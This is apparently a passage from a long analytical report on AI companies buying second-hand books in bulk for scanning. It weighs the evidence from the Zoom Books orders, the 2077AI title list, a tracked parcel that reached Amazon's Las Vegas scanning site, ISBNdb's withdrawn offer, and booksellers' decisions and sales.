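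Several headlines go further and refer to AI companies emptying the shops. SRF writes in its headline that AI firms are buying second-hand bookshops empty (*leer*), and Heute makes the same claim about German bookshops in *Deshalb kaufen KI-Firmen jetzt deutsche Buchläden leer* (2026). Tischer phrased the headline as a question.

None of the dealers quoted in the coverage describes selling a whole stock. A purchase of 1,000 books would take 5% of a 20,000-book stock. Maxwell's House of Books has about 40,000 books, so an order for 70 would take less than 0.2%. Wagner called the sales "a nice little bonus" and expected them to stop soon. Even the order to Kennys, five times the German maximum, was for a list of assorted titles.

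Two other statements give the headlines little support. Steiner's informant was making more than half of all sales to two companies, but that is a share of the books sold in a period, and it can be high even when few of the dealer's books have sold. The Next Web says that Nick Dawes, an Australian dealer with about 500,000 books, would happily sell in bulk, but it reports no actual sale. The buyers' method also makes an empty shop unlikely, because someone working from a list of ISBNs leaves behind every book that has no ISBN or isn't on the list. A small online dealer who stocked only modern non-fiction could perhaps lose most of it this way, but no report names one who did.

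### Zoom Books' account of itself

Zoom Books, which calls itself North America's leading book-recycling company, says it buys used books, accepts donations, sells what it can and recycles the rest. It has denied Demócrata's accusations several times, in slightly different words.

*Zoom Books Responds To Accusations of Selling Books For AI Scraping* (Somers, 2026) reported the company's firmest denial on 27 May, a statement sent to the trade newsletter Publishers Lunch. Zoom Books called Demócrata's claims "categorically false" and wrote that it "does not digitize or destroy used or new books" to train AI models, "nor for any other purpose". It told SRF that the purchases were part of a regular recycling and trading business. According to The Next Web, it told the Guardian that it resells books intact, does not digitise them, and recycles only those it cannot find a new home for.

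The first and last of these are not quite consistent, since recycling a book destroys it. Presumably the company meant that it doesn't destroy books in order to scan them. More importantly, Zoom Books would not tell the Guardian whether it sells intact books to AI companies that then scan them, saying that its commercial agreements require confidentiality. Reed Pannell, its chief growth officer, similarly told German reporters that the company could not disclose who buys the books it resells.

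xaviviro, in *L'espoli silenciós II*, a Catalan blog post that quotes Pannell's answer, points out that the denial is compatible with the accusation. If Zoom Books sold a pallet of books to a scanning company, every one of its statements about digitising and reselling would still be true. Confidentiality clauses are common in wholesale trade, so the refusal doesn't imply that the customers are AI companies. But a company under this much suspicion would have an obvious interest in ruling them out if it could, even without naming anyone.

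The same blogger, xaviviro, also claims that Zoom Books published articles on its website about the lawsuits against AI companies, then deleted them when booksellers began to complain. One supposedly described buying used books wholesale, scanning them and destroying them as a newly validated business model. This is not the "irrefutable proof" the blogger calls it, because the pages no longer load and, by the blogger's own account, the Internet Archive's copies are gone too, leaving only the blogger's quotation in Catalan. Even if the quotation is accurate, it describes what AI companies do. It would show that someone at Zoom Books had noticed a market and perhaps hoped to supply it, but not that the company had made a sale.

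Pannell's career is stronger circumstantial evidence. CBC found that Pannell had been a business development director at World of Books, the British reseller that appears in the court documents as one of Anthropic's suppliers. Someone with that background would probably know that AI companies buy in bulk, but it does not show who Zoom Books' customers are now. Anthropic says it has never bought from Zoom Books.

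### The 2077AI list

The request that Pieter de Vries received in Haarlem is a different kind of evidence from the night orders, although many articles do not distinguish between them. It came by email from a woman who said her company was 2077AI, which is based in Singapore. *Rare book dealers fear tech firms are destroying obscure editions* (NL Times, 2026), which draws on the Dutch broadcaster BNR, quotes her as saying that the company had joined "a new project focused on collecting books in multiple languages", mainly English for the time being. She had attached a list and planned "a fairly large order".

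De Vries gave the email and the spreadsheet to Sataua, who counted 3,001 titles. Most came from academic publishers such as Emerald, Elsevier, Wiley, Routledge and Oxford University Press, and most dated from 2020 and 2021. Their subjects ranged from business and education to engineering and medicine. A few were older, and NL Times cited *Distinct Element Modelling in Geomechanics* (1999) and *Laser Shock Peening of Advanced Ceramics* (2018). The sender wanted booksellers to check their stock for the titles, quote prices and estimate the cost of shipping to China.

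De Vries stopped reading after a few lines and sent no quote. De Vries told Sataua that several other Dutch antiquarian dealers had received the same message and also ignored it. No sale from the list is known. NL Times writes that booksellers in Switzerland, Spain and Germany had received "nearly identical requests". Its example is the orders Zoom Books placed at night with the German dealer, but these differ from the Dutch request in almost every respect. They were real orders for older books, placed through marketplaces and sent towards North America.

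The list is the clearest example of a buyer working from ISBNs. It went to rare book dealers who were very unlikely to have recent engineering monographs, which suggests that the sender was writing to booksellers indiscriminately. The books were to go to China, where Judge Alsup's ruling has no force, so the legal advantage of cutting up purchased books in the United States cannot explain the request. The email never mentioned AI, and 2077AI did not answer Fortune's questions about the purpose, but the company's name suggests AI training.

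Peter Sellers, one of the owners of the Toronto bookshop Sellers & Newel, began getting suspicious calls about bulk orders around June. A representative of Innodata, a company that prepares data for AI developers, made a similar approach to him on LinkedIn, writing that it was "currently looking to purchase large volumes of secondhand books" and wanted sourcing partners. MobileSyrup's account doesn't mention a sale either, but it does show an AI data company seeking the same kind of books that small dealers had been selling to strangers.

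### Training, resale, recycling or fraud

Many dealers suspected fraud before they suspected AI, because an unknown company was ordering hundreds of unwanted books at full price. In a common payment scam, the seller ships the goods and the payment is then reversed. Amazon sellers begged Amazon to tell them whether the Zoom Books orders were genuine. Since then Hennwack has reported being paid in advance, and Brown and Wagner have counted the proceeds as income. None of the dealers quoted in the coverage has described losing the money afterwards, although a fraud on this scale would have produced victims by the summer.

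Recycling cannot be the purpose of the orders either, because nobody can recover a book's asking price plus postage by pulping it. Recyclers make money on paper they get for very little. At most, some of the books are recycled later.

Resale is a much better explanation. Steiner quotes a seller who thought Zoom Books was trying to become the place to go for niche titles. The seller reasoned that it already had the popular ones, and that if it also owned the only copies of 100,000 obscure books, anyone who wanted one would have to buy from it. The seller admitted that this "doesn't make the most sense", but thought a well-funded company might try it. The theory explains a good deal, since a reseller building a catalogue would order by ISBN, use software, choose slow-selling titles and ship to its home market. Zoom Books' co-founder had written on LinkedIn that the company was "expanding aggressively".

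SRF's dealer ruled out resale because the books were worthless and Zoom Books always took exactly one copy of a title. But the books had failed to sell at one small shop, which doesn't show that they had no buyers elsewhere. A small dealer also usually has only one copy of a title to sell, so the single-copy orders don't show that the buyer wanted only one. Comparing orders across dealers would be more useful, because a company trying to corner the market in a title has to buy every copy, while a company that needs the text has no use for a second. Resale would look more likely if five shops in the German forum had each sold Zoom Books the same regional history, and scanning would look more likely if the program always stopped after the first copy. The dealer also cited photographs of books thrown into large crates, which no bookseller would do, but a company that handles used books by the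 ton might treat them that way.

Resale is a poor explanation for the choice of language and subject. Few North American readers want a German screenwriting guide or the history of a Wellington anglers' club, and a reseller would have to pay for storage for years while waiting for each buyer. An AI developer wants such books because few people have read or digitised them, and it needs each one only once. Indifference to price also fits AI training, because getting the text matters more to the developer than saving a few dollars a book. Kennys noticed that nobody rang to haggle, as a library or university buying on that scale would have done.

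This is an argument by elimination, so it is only as good as its list of alternatives. The dealers' accounts also give it less independent support than their number suggests. Book Haven published its AI explanation on 8 May, barely a week after the first night orders, and based it on the Washington Post's January article about Anthropic. Dealers who searched for Zoom Books after that found this explanation. Fellner looked up the company's name and discovered other recipients, and the owner of Maxwell's made the connection with the help of national news reports. The dealers' accounts of what they were asked to sell are independent of one another, but their accounts of the reason mostly aren't. Most of them couldn't check the reason because, as Fast Company Middle East notes, marketplaces such as Biblio hide the buyer's identity.

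The blog post *Someone Is Mysteriously Snapping Up Used Books Around the World* (ayjay, 2026) quotes The Atlantic's assessment that it is "very possible" the books are going to AI companies, but that nobody knows how many of the orders come from them or whether the books will be destroyed. This seems about right, though "probable" would be fair for the obscure foreign-language titles. 404 Media followed one shipment to an Amazon site in Las Vegas, but the other orders have been traced no further than a warehouse.

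The books could also be bought for both resale and AI training. Zoom Books may be selling to AI developers under the agreements it won't discuss, or it may be buying niche titles that it expects developers to want, without yet having a customer for most of them. In the second case, many of the books would still be intact. Wagner's biography of Bismarck may have been scanned within days of reaching Chicago, or it may still be in a crate there.

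## What a tracked parcel and a broker's offers show

Dealers who sold to Zoom Books could trace their books only as far as a warehouse. A US reporter tracked a different bulk order further, to a building where workers cut up and scan books.

### Following one order to Las Vegas

In July 2026 a bookseller received an order for about 1,000 books through the marketplace Biblio and suspected that the anonymous buyer was an AI company. *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* (Maiberg, 2026) reports that the bookseller hid an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device supplied by 404 Media, in one of the books. An AirTag relies on nearby iPhones to report its position (GeekWire, *How an AirTag planted by a reporter led to a secret Amazon*, 2026), so Maiberg received only intermittent location reports.

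The bookseller sent the order to Biblio, and the tracker first appeared at an airport in California. It flew to Milwaukee, Wisconsin, and later that day reached a warehouse near Kenosha, about 30 miles south, owned by Trifinity, a shipping and distribution company. After about two weeks there, it went west, apparently by truck, passing Colorado Springs and stopping overnight in Grand Junction, Colorado. The next day it arrived at LAS8, an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas.

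An Amazon address alone would have proved little, because Amazon is a large bookseller and could have been buying stock. The tracker's arrival at LAS8 was especially confusing, since that site mostly prints new books to order. But the tracker was at the north end of the building, where Amazon employees on a workers' forum had described a separate operation with its own code, VGT3. VGT3's logo is a *Tyrannosaurus rex* holding an open book. The case against Amazon therefore depends on both the tracker's position and the workers' descriptions of what happens there.

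### Inside VGT3

According to the forum posts, some employees cut books while others received them and scanned their barcodes. About a week after the first article, an anonymous worker gave a fuller description in 404 Media's *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training*. The worker had mainly unpacked boxes, but had walked past the other stations and seen the machines.

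Unpackers put the books into plastic bins, which go by the pallet to a receiving area. The worker had heard that staff there scan the barcodes to see whether Amazon needs each book and to weed out duplicates. An operator then slides a book under a protective cover, takes both hands away and presses a button, and a blade cuts off the spine. The loose pages go onto carts with pieces of cardboard, apparently to keep the books separate. The worker estimated that there were 20 to 25 scanners and compared them to cash-counting machines. After scanning, staff throw the pages into a large cardboard box, where the books get mixed together.

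The check for duplicates suggests that Amazon wants each book for its text rather than for resale. Colleagues told the worker that rejected books go back to the vendors, but the worker doubted this after seeing the books thrown into boxes six or seven feet tall beside the cutting area. If the worker is right, Amazon may be discarding some books without scanning them, but nobody in the interview had seen where the boxes went.

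Many of the early books were brand new, and others looked like library discards. There were German and Russian books, whole pallets of Japanese books, many still sealed, and boxes from London that included books from the University of London and papers presented to the British Parliament. The parliamentary papers were probably ordinary government publications that the public can buy. The worker did not know who had supplied any of this. US law is one possible reason for sending British books to Nevada. According to The Next Web's *An AirTag in a rare book led to an Amazon book scanning*, Emily Hudson, a copyright specialist at Oxford, told the BBC that in Britain both building a training library and training on it normally require the copyright owner's permission.

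At the 80 to 120 pages a minute that Geekweek reported for this kind of machine, VGT3's 20 to 25 scanners could process about 2,600 to 4,800 books of 300 pages in an eight-hour shift if they ran without a break. The order that 404 Media tracked would have kept them busy for two or three hours. Real output must be lower, since people have to load the machines and clear jams, but a site like this would still need a constant supply from many sellers. Forum posts that The Next Web summarises suggest that VGT3 ran short of books earlier in 2026, that it ran out completely at one point, and that some employees feared it would close. The risk of running out could also explain why bulk buyers rarely haggle, because idle staff and machines may cost more than a few dollars' discount on each book would save.

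### Whether the scans are for AI

Amazon told 404 Media that it buys books commercially "to help develop and improve the products and services our customers use". It gave the same answer to GeekWire, Ars Technica and City AM (*Amazon says it buys books in bulk to ‘improve products’*). The answer did not name a product or mention AI. The products could include Amazon's own AI models, called Nova, or its Kindle e-readers. The worker said that managers had at first told staff the scans were for Kindles.

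The worker didn't believe this, because Amazon would need the rights to sell the books electronically. That is a good objection for most books printed since 1970, which are still in copyright, and it applies equally to the idea that Amazon is scanning old books so that the print-on-demand business next door can reprint them. The worker said of the real purpose, "Then I saw it was for AI," but didn't explain how they saw this.

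GeekWire considered another possibility, Search Inside the Book, which lets Amazon's customers search a book's text before buying it. Publishers supply the files for that feature, so Amazon doesn't need to buy used copies for it. AI training is the most likely remaining explanation, especially given the range of languages and subjects. It requires no licence if other courts accept Judge Alsup's reasoning. But 404 Media's headline presents this explanation as settled by calling VGT3 an "AI Training Facility". The label is also slightly misleading, because employees describe scanning there, and any training on the text would take place in a data centre.

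Amazon has not matched Anthropic's public assurance about rare books either, but Musk's AI company, xAI, has given a similar one, according to The Next Web.

### How rare the books were

404 Media called the shipment "rare books", but the accounts in GeekWire, City AM and Tech Brew give neither the tracked book's title nor the number of surviving copies, so nobody can check its rarity in a library catalogue. The bookseller, quoted in Creative Bloq's *Amazon's massacre of rare books is a betrayal of the brand's origins*, said that the books had historical, intellectual and sentimental value, and that AI companies want only "a bunch of words strung together". Pape (2026), in *Even Amazon is destroying rare books to train its AI*, takes 404 Media's report as confirmation that the shipment contained nothing of cultural or historical significance. The bookseller had handled the books and is the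 better witness to their value, but books can be valuable without being rare.

Tech Brew's *Pulp nonfiction* explains that "rare" here meant books on niche subjects with few copies left. Its example, from a bookseller describing the bulk orders in general, is *How to Use Corel WordPerfect 1991*. The title must be slightly wrong, because Corel did not own WordPerfect until 1996. An old software manual like this may be hard to find for sale because hardly anyone kept it, but several libraries may still have it. There is no evidence that the tracked book was a last copy, meaning the only known surviving copy of an edition or one of very few.

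Maiberg's reporting also supports the theory that buyers work through lists of ISBNs. But the evidence FlowingData quotes is one bookseller's remark that very large orders left out rare books without ISBNs. GeekWire attributes the remark to "booksellers", which makes it sound better established than it is. The omission would also be stronger evidence if the bookseller had many older books for sale at the time, but it isn't clear from the quoted passage whether they did.

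Workers at VGT3 scan the barcode or ISBN before the pages, which Maiberg considers further support. This is weaker evidence, since any large warehouse would identify its stock that way whether or not it had chosen the books from a list. The check for duplicates is stronger evidence than the scan because it requires a record of what Amazon already has, and Amazon could easily use that record to decide what to buy next.

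### What a single tracker can establish

The AirTag reached a place where, according to the workers, people cut up books all day. If it had turned up in a reseller's storeroom, the bookseller's theory that the books were for AI training would have looked weaker.

But the tracker followed only one book, from an order that 404 Media chose because the seller was already suspicious of it. The other 999 or so books probably travelled with the tracked one, although Trifinity could have divided the shipment during the two weeks in Wisconsin. The tracker also does not show what happened to the book after it arrived. VGT3 may have cut it up or rejected it as a duplicate.

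A single tracker also cannot show what share of bulk orders go to scanners. GeekWire compares the experiment with the work of the Basel Action Network, a Seattle non-profit that began hiding trackers in old printers and monitors in 2014 to see where electronic waste ends up. It left the devices at charity shops and recyclers around the country, and nearly a third went abroad. The organisation could report a proportion because it had tracked many devices. 404 Media's result shows that at least one bulk order went to Amazon, but Amazon could equally have bought most of the obscure books sold in 2026 or a small fraction of them.

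### ISBNdb's offer

ISBNdb's offer to supply AI developers with printed books became public four weeks before the Amazon investigation, and many readers took it as proof that the trade existed. 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* quoted the company's website, where ISBNdb told prospective clients that "The world's best AI training data is sitting on a shelf" and warned them that "the optics problem is real". Sataua reports that ISBNdb advertised orders of 1,000 to one million books and described the service as tailored to "LLM [large language model] training needs".

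According to TechSpot, ISBNdb also addressed the legal and moral objections in its sales material, citing Alsup's reasoning and arguing that buying second-hand books in bulk does not deprive their creators of income. Authors earn nothing when a used book is resold, but the argument leaves out the licence fee that an AI developer might otherwise have paid them.

On 30 July, nine days after the story appeared, ISBNdb announced that it had removed the page. According to 404 Media, it called the page "a test of market interest" and said it had never bought, scanned or sold a book, for AI training or any other purpose. ISBNdb told Fortune that the service had never launched.

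ISBNdb says it has sold no books at all. It had an obvious reason to play down the offer after the backlash, but companies do sometimes advertise a service before building it to see whether anyone enquires. Neither 404 Media's follow-up nor Sataua's article identifies a customer or a delivery that would contradict the denial. Zoom Books' denial was narrower, because it left open the possibility of selling intact books to companies that scan them.

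Reports that treat the offer as a working business therefore go beyond the evidence. The first 404 Media article did this in its subheading, which described ISBNdb as a company that "sources printed books for AI companies". The headline of the follow-up said that the company "stops", which implies that it had been making sales. The news.com.au story quoted the same sales pitch under a headline about AI labs shredding millions of rare books. Maiberg complained in 404 Media's *Behind the Blog* that a viral post on X had misrepresented the July article and caused confusion.

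The withdrawn page is still evidence that ISBNdb had an idea of what AI developers might want and expected them to worry about publicity. Anthropic's emails show that at least one developer did worry about it. But the page cannot show how many books anyone bought, because it reflects only a supplier's guess about demand.

### How buyers stay hidden

Much of the secrecy comes from the ordinary workings of online bookselling. For orders like the one 404 Media tracked, the marketplace does not tell the seller who the buyer is. The seller posts the books to a warehouse the marketplace runs, where staff sort them and send them on. A marketplace can have innocent reasons for this. Combining parcels from many shops saves postage, and a seller who doesn't know the customer cannot arrange the next sale privately and avoid the commission. Biblio did not answer 404 Media's request for comment.

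Even the tracker did not show whose account had placed the order. It may have been Amazon's own, but the worker's remark about returning books to "vendors" suggests that outside suppliers provide at least some of the stock. Such suppliers' contracts can also keep customers' names secret, and Zoom Books cited confidentiality terms to avoid naming its own. A bookseller who asks a supplier where a book went may therefore get a truthful answer that doesn't identify the final buyer.

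Buyers who contact a shop directly have to hide their identity themselves. City AM reports that the London dealer with the two anonymous enquiries asked who the senders were and where the books would go, and neither replied. Such silence may come from a secretive AI company or from a fraudster who has moved on to an easier target.

The table compares how far the evidence reaches in the three best-known cases.

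| Link in the chain | Anthropic | The order 404 Media tracked | Zoom Books orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Large resellers, named in court papers | One anonymous bookseller | Dealers in several countries |
| Who placed the order | Anthropic | Unknown | Zoom Books |
| Where the books went | Scanning contractors | Amazon's VGT3 | North American warehouses |
| Cutting and scanning | Court findings | Workers' accounts of the site | No direct evidence |
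| Use in AI training | Court findings, for some of the books | Probable, but Amazon won't say | Suspected |

The biggest gap is in the last column, which covers most of the orders that alarmed European dealers. The books from Berlin and Wellington could have gone to VGT3, another company's scanners or a reseller. 404 Media's tracker followed a different order, so it does not show where these books went.

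Researchers could repeat the experiment with thirty AirTags, which would cost $870. Hiding them in orders from different countries would give a first idea of how many bulk orders end at a scanning site. This may be harder now that buyers know to look for AirTags, and an AirTag that has been away from its owner for long enough beeps when someone moves it.

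## How booksellers responded and what the orders did to their sales

Most booksellers who received bulk orders had to decide whether to fill them without knowing who the buyer was. Some stood to earn little from them. The four books that Brown believes went to AI companies brought in $439 before commission, or about $110 each. Other booksellers had their best months in years because of the orders.

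### What the orders earned

Jessica DuPont, who has run Half Moon Used Books in Troy, New York, for 17 years, used to get one or two orders a month through the marketplace Alibris. In March 2026, according to Hell Gate's *The AI Book Devourer Is Feasting on New York's Bookstores*, unfamiliar companies began placing as many as 60 a day. Over two months DuPont earned about $38,000 after Alibris took its 20% commission, so the buyers must have paid around $47,500. The average order was probably well above $13, which is about what it would have been if 60 orders had arrived every day.

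*AI's Need for Content Has Put Rare-Book Dealers in a Bind*, a Wall Street Journal article of 22 August, includes similar accounts from other American sellers. James Payne, a rare-book dealer in Brooklyn, had roughly doubled his revenue since the same point in 2025 by selling titles such as *Marriage Litigation in Medieval England*. If his ordinary sales held steady, about half of his revenue now comes from the new buyers. Mike Floreani, a Texas divorce lawyer who also sells books online, had set a sales record in each of the previous three months. At Second Story Books, near Washington, DC, sales volume had "skyrocketed" since the spring, although the article gives no figure.

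Stuart Manley of Barter Books in Britain told the BBC that a single order had brought in as much as the shop usually makes in a week, according to Gizmodo's *Used Booksellers Are Racking Up Huge Sales*. The Irish Times' *A ‘bananas’ order for 5,000 obscure titles from a bookshop in Galway* (2026) reports that Berlin booksellers received mass orders worth between €10,000 and €50,000. An order that size would be much more than the "nice little bonus" the Berlin dealer Matthias Wagner described, so the amounts must have varied widely from shop to shop.

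These sellers all spoke to reporters because something unusual had happened to them, and shops that received no strange orders don't make the news. Pieter de Vries ignored the request for 3,001 titles and earned nothing from it. The accounts show that the orders transformed some small businesses for a few months, but they can't be used to calculate an average effect across the trade.

The largest sales may also be missing. Chuck Roberts, of the "Book Rush" posts, estimated that a million books would stretch for nearly twenty miles, but Brown doesn't say how many Wonder Book had sold. Rare Book Monthly attributes the silence of most European sellers to non-disclosure agreements. That explanation can hardly apply to dealers who sold through a marketplace and never learned the buyer's name, and many of them have talked freely. It is more plausible for companies that supply an AI developer directly,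 which are also likely to have sold the most.

On 8 September, the Swiss business magazine Bilanz published the Journal's article in German as *Alte Bücher werden in kleine Stücke zerlegt und für KI-Training genutzt* (2026). A line above the headline announced that sales of rare books were booming. But Floreani's recent sales included a 2012 guide to Texas civil procedure and a book about a Swedish comedy team. Asked whether such books were cultural artefacts, Floreani said, "I can categorically tell you that they're not."

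### Why dealers wanted the orders

Used booksellers often keep a book for decades, while most retailers clear out anything that hasn't sold within a few months. A $20 book with a one-in-twenty chance of selling in any given year earns the dealer an average of $1 a year, which has to cover the shelf space and the work of keeping it listed. A buyer who pays the full $20 today is offering the dealer far more than the book is worth sitting on the shelf.

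One bookseller told Brown that 80% of the books sold to bulk buyers had been listed for 15 or 20 years, and called the orders "somewhat of a redemption" for half a century of over-buying. Those books would almost certainly have been thrown out or donated eventually. Floreani had considered taking some of his "dead stock" to a recycling centre. The South African dealer who wrote to Brown would have had to dump apartheid history and obscure local histories along with the cookery books. That dealer works in an isolated place with no passing customers and welcomes online orders from anyone.

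London dealers describe the same relief. David Tobin of Walden Books told the BBC that it was "very nice" to sell titles that had been unsold for many years, but that it would be sad if the buyers destroyed them. Another dealer, quoted in Westminster Extra's *‘AI behemoths’ buy books no one wants*, said that many of the books had "languished on shelves" and that selling them was not "a terrible thing", but thought AI was making people more stupid.

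Dealers' claim that the books would have ended up in a skip anyway fits what they had been doing before 2026, though they have an interest in believing it. Ordinary neglect was already destroying many of these books, but that doesn't mean they were plentiful. A local history can fail to sell for twenty years in one shop while hardly any other shop or library has a copy.

DuPont's reasons were more pressing. She had had a very bad 2025, and called the orders "a windfall that allowed me to keep my two assistants". She could not imagine telling them they would lose their jobs over books nobody else had wanted. She said she might do the same again, though she felt terrible admitting it.

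The orders also created work. According to Dow Jones, some shops that had never packed more than 20 books at once had to ship 200. DuPont's buyers instead ordered each book separately, which she considered an attempt to hide where the books were going and "exceptionally wasteful" of packaging. Bright reports in *Second hand bookdealers report boom in titles ‘nobody wanted’ to feed A.I* that dealers in Camden, north London, also received hundreds of single-book orders over about three months. Separate orders require more labels, boxes and trips to the post office for the same income.

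### What sellers could find out

Some sellers tried to learn more before deciding what to do. DuPont emailed Alibris, which replied that the orders came from a new client and, when she pressed, admitted that it did not know where the books would end up. The names on the orders were more informative. DuPont's customers included "Green Parrot Project", "Blue Finch Project" and "Scan PB". The first two also appear in the Journal's list of mystery buyers, next to a "Red Sparrow Project", and one order Brown received had "SCAN" in the shipping name. The Westminster dealer thought several companies were one organisation, because they ordered in the same way and used similar addresses. The matching bird names on orders to separate shops also suggest a single organisation.

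A seller in the Pacific Northwest went further and hid flat trackers behind the dust-jacket flaps of books in two shipments, in late June and early July. One book passed through an Alibris warehouse in Ohio and stopped at an industrial complex in Addison, Illinois, at an address that matched a company with a large book-scanning business. The other went to Kenosha, Wisconsin, and then to a part of Las Vegas with at least two Amazon sites, the same route 404 Media's AirTag took. The seller's tracker then moved on to Mexicali, Mexico, where the map shows a large recycled-paper factory. The seller could not determine the exact address, but a book being sent to another reader would be unlikely to end up there.

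These journeys make it much more likely that bulk orders were supplying more than one scanning operation. They also made it less reasonable for booksellers to claim ignorance. In March, DuPont had only odd company names to go on, and the marketplace couldn't answer her questions. A dealer who filled a similar order in September had published evidence that some of these books went to scanners, but still couldn't tell whether a particular order would.

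By then, suspicion had spread well beyond the dealers who first compared notes online. ABC13 Houston's *Suspicious orders at a Spring Branch-area bookstore, owner says* (2026) featured Becker's Books, a second-generation family shop. Its owner had recently been getting many orders that he called suspicious, and he thought AI had something to do with them.

### Selling, withholding and refusing

Brown asked other booksellers how they felt about selling to AI companies and found mostly distaste. A typical reply was "I'd hate to be sending good books to be destroyed". Another bookseller called the sales "ultimately an unsatisfying set of transactions".

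Brown calls the survey informal, and it can't be used to estimate percentages. He doesn't say how many people he asked, how he chose them or how many had received bulk orders. The respondents are anonymous and were answering a colleague who had strong views on the sales. Dealers who were happy to sell everything may have been less inclined to reply, or to say so. The answers also describe how booksellers felt, which often didn't match what they did, since many who disliked the sales made them anyway. The survey is most useful as a record of the reasons booksellers gave for their views.

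Ken Gloss, who owns the Brattle Book Shop in Boston, has had several unexpected anonymous orders for obscure titles, none of antique value. He doesn't want to know what customers do with their purchases, and says in Kiowa County Press' *Destructive AI book scanning practices raise concern for rare books* that another use for a book is "more up to them". He admits that cutting up books reminds people of book burning but points out that people recycle and throw away books every day.

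This position rests on principle as well as convenience. Booksellers have long defended the right to buy any book, and many support campaigns against book bans. A dealer who questions one customer's motives has less standing to object when someone else questions another's. Brown takes the principle seriously but wonders whether it still applies when the reader is a machine. One could argue that it doesn't, because it protects people who want to read, and a company that scans books isn't denied an idea when a shop refuses its order. But Gloss's practical point still holds, because marketplace sellers can't reliably tell such a company from a scholar with a freight account.

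According to Brown, most booksellers seem to be looking for a compromise in which they sell ordinary books but hold back those whose value as objects outweighs an AI company's need for the text. The dealer with the 15-to-20-year-old listings cancelled orders for several books that were "too rare/important/cool" to risk.

Booksellers sometimes consider more than price when deciding whether to sell a book. Brown refused to supply a $90 copy of *Futuria Fantasia*, which collects a magazine Ray Bradbury made as a teenager. Bradbury had inscribed the copy to Tom, a customer of Brown's who had since died, and Brown was sure Tom would not have wanted it cut up. He told the Journal that "if we're going to save the signed copies, we have to sacrifice the unsigned," and he asked another seller to supply an unsigned copy instead.

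That solution works when there is an unsigned copy to sacrifice, but sometimes the collectible copy is the only one for sale. A dealer then can't save the object without also withholding the text. One of Brown's correspondents faced this problem with an uncommon work on Chicana anarchism, a radical tradition among Mexican American women. Language models favour what appears often in their training material, and withholding books from outside the mainstream makes that worse. Brown doesn't know whether the bookseller should keep the book for a future reader involved in radical politics or let at least one AI model be trained on it.

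The argument for sending the book is weaker than it first appears. If text that recurs in the training data has the most effect on a model, one book among millions will have little influence. It might still help a model answer a question about that particular movement, but only if the company chose the scan for training, and Anthropic used only a fraction of the books it had scanned. A reader who finds the printed book can use all of it. The case for keeping it would be weaker if several libraries already had copies.

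Derek Walker of McNaughtan's, a bookshop in Edinburgh, told the BBC that he makes a similar distinction. A recent academic book may exist in only 100 copies, but if 75 are in libraries, losing one from the market is "perhaps not such a great loss". Losing a book like the only known surviving copy of an 18th-century edition, which Walker has also sold, would be much more serious.

Drawing that distinction takes time that a small shop may not have. If looking up a title in library catalogues takes five minutes, an order for 200 books requires nearly 17 hours of checking. The Westminster dealer was confident that nobody was "buying the last copy and destroying it", but Allan Stypeck of Second Story Books worries that he may be selling such a copy. Neither describes having checked, and Stypeck's shop has 75,000 books online. The shop was still in talks to sell directly to one of the bulk buyers.

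A few booksellers refused the orders altogether. One told Brown, "This isn't bookselling." Maxwell's House of Books in California turned down large orders after it linked them to AI companies. Hans Fellner, in Luxembourg, refused as a commercial precaution rather than in protest.

Refusing orders hurts a bookseller's standing on a marketplace. The bookseller who spoke to Brown reported "a massive hit to my fulfillment rating", the score that reflects how reliably a seller ships what customers order. Such scores are meant to protect buyers from sellers who list books they don't have. Unless the marketplace makes an exception, an order cancelled on principle counts against the dealer just as one cancelled over a lost book does.

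The penalty for cancelling is worse when each book is ordered separately. Before March, DuPont received one or two orders a month through Alibris. If the rating is simply the share of orders filled, a seller in her position who cancelled one day's 60 orders and filled the usual two would have filled about 3% of that month's orders. If the same 60 books had come as a single order, the seller would have filled two out of three. A shop that relies mainly on online sales might not survive a 3% rating, so the rating system puts pressure on reluctant dealers to sell.

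A dealer who refuses an order saves that copy, but often doesn't stop the title from being scanned. If ten shops list the same textbook and nine refuse, the buyer gets it from the tenth. When only one copy is for sale, its dealer can stop the purchase. This favours the middle position, in which dealers sell common books but try to hold back scarce ones, because refusing makes the most difference for scarce books.

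Book Haven in New Zealand made a much stronger accusation than most. EcommerceBytes, the site that published Steiner's account of the Zoom Books orders, quotes the shop as writing that the destruction is part of a plan for AI to be "the sole proprietor of all knowledge". The available evidence is against this. Anthropic's papers give cost as the reason for cutting the books, and destroying one copy of a title gives a company no control over the text while other copies exist in libraries or elsewhere. If the destroyed copy was the last, however, the company would hold the only text, whether or not it had planned to.

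### What trade organisations said and did

The Antiquarian Booksellers' Association of America represents dealers in rare and collectible books. Its executive director, Susan Benne, told the Commonwealth News Service that she and other members had not heard of anyone buying rare books solely to train AI models, though they had seen the stories online. She said she understood why losing books was "really, really upsetting" to people who value print, whether the cause was a fire, a natural disaster or an AI company.

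Her statement is some evidence that AI companies were not systematically hunting for rare books, which fits the buyers' preference for ISBNs. But it doesn't rule out individual losses, because a member who sold a scarce book through a marketplace to "Blue Finch Project" would have had no way to learn what it was for. The statement also doesn't cover the cheap but scarce books that general dealers sell.

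Benne added that independent bookshops were thriving despite AI, and the article reports that sales in physical shops were up nearly 6% from 2024. Most of the bulk orders came through websites, so this figure is of little use for judging their effect.

Ingram, a large wholesaler of new books, wrote to publishers in January about AI companies buying printed books and told them they could opt out of such sales, Publishers Weekly reported. A publisher can refuse all of these buyers by answering the letter. The opt-out depends on Ingram knowing which of its customers are AI companies, which it says it does. Alibris told DuPont that it didn't know where her books were going. A marketplace in that position would have to require bulk buyers to state their purpose before it could offer its sellers the same choice.

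An opt-out at Ingram also does nothing about copies that are already second-hand, since publishers have no say in resale.

### Prices and the end of the demand

When DuPont noticed that the buyers did not seem to care what they paid, she raised her prices by 10%, and the orders kept coming. Even if the increase applied to every book she sold, it would account for at most about $3,500 of her $38,000, so nearly all of the gain came from selling more books. The Journal's dealers also noticed that nobody haggled. These accounts show that some buyers would have paid more, but not that used-book prices rose in general.

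Prices could rise for ordinary readers even if no dealer raised an asking price. Brown's $150 first edition of *Tubby and the Poo-Bah* was the cheapest copy on AbeBooks, so after he sold it, the next customer had to pay the second-cheapest seller's price. The difference might be a few cents for a common paperback but could be large for a specialised monograph with three copies on the market. If a monograph had only one copy for sale, there would be nothing left to buy. Measuring this effect would require recording asking prices before and after the orders for the titles on a buyer's list.

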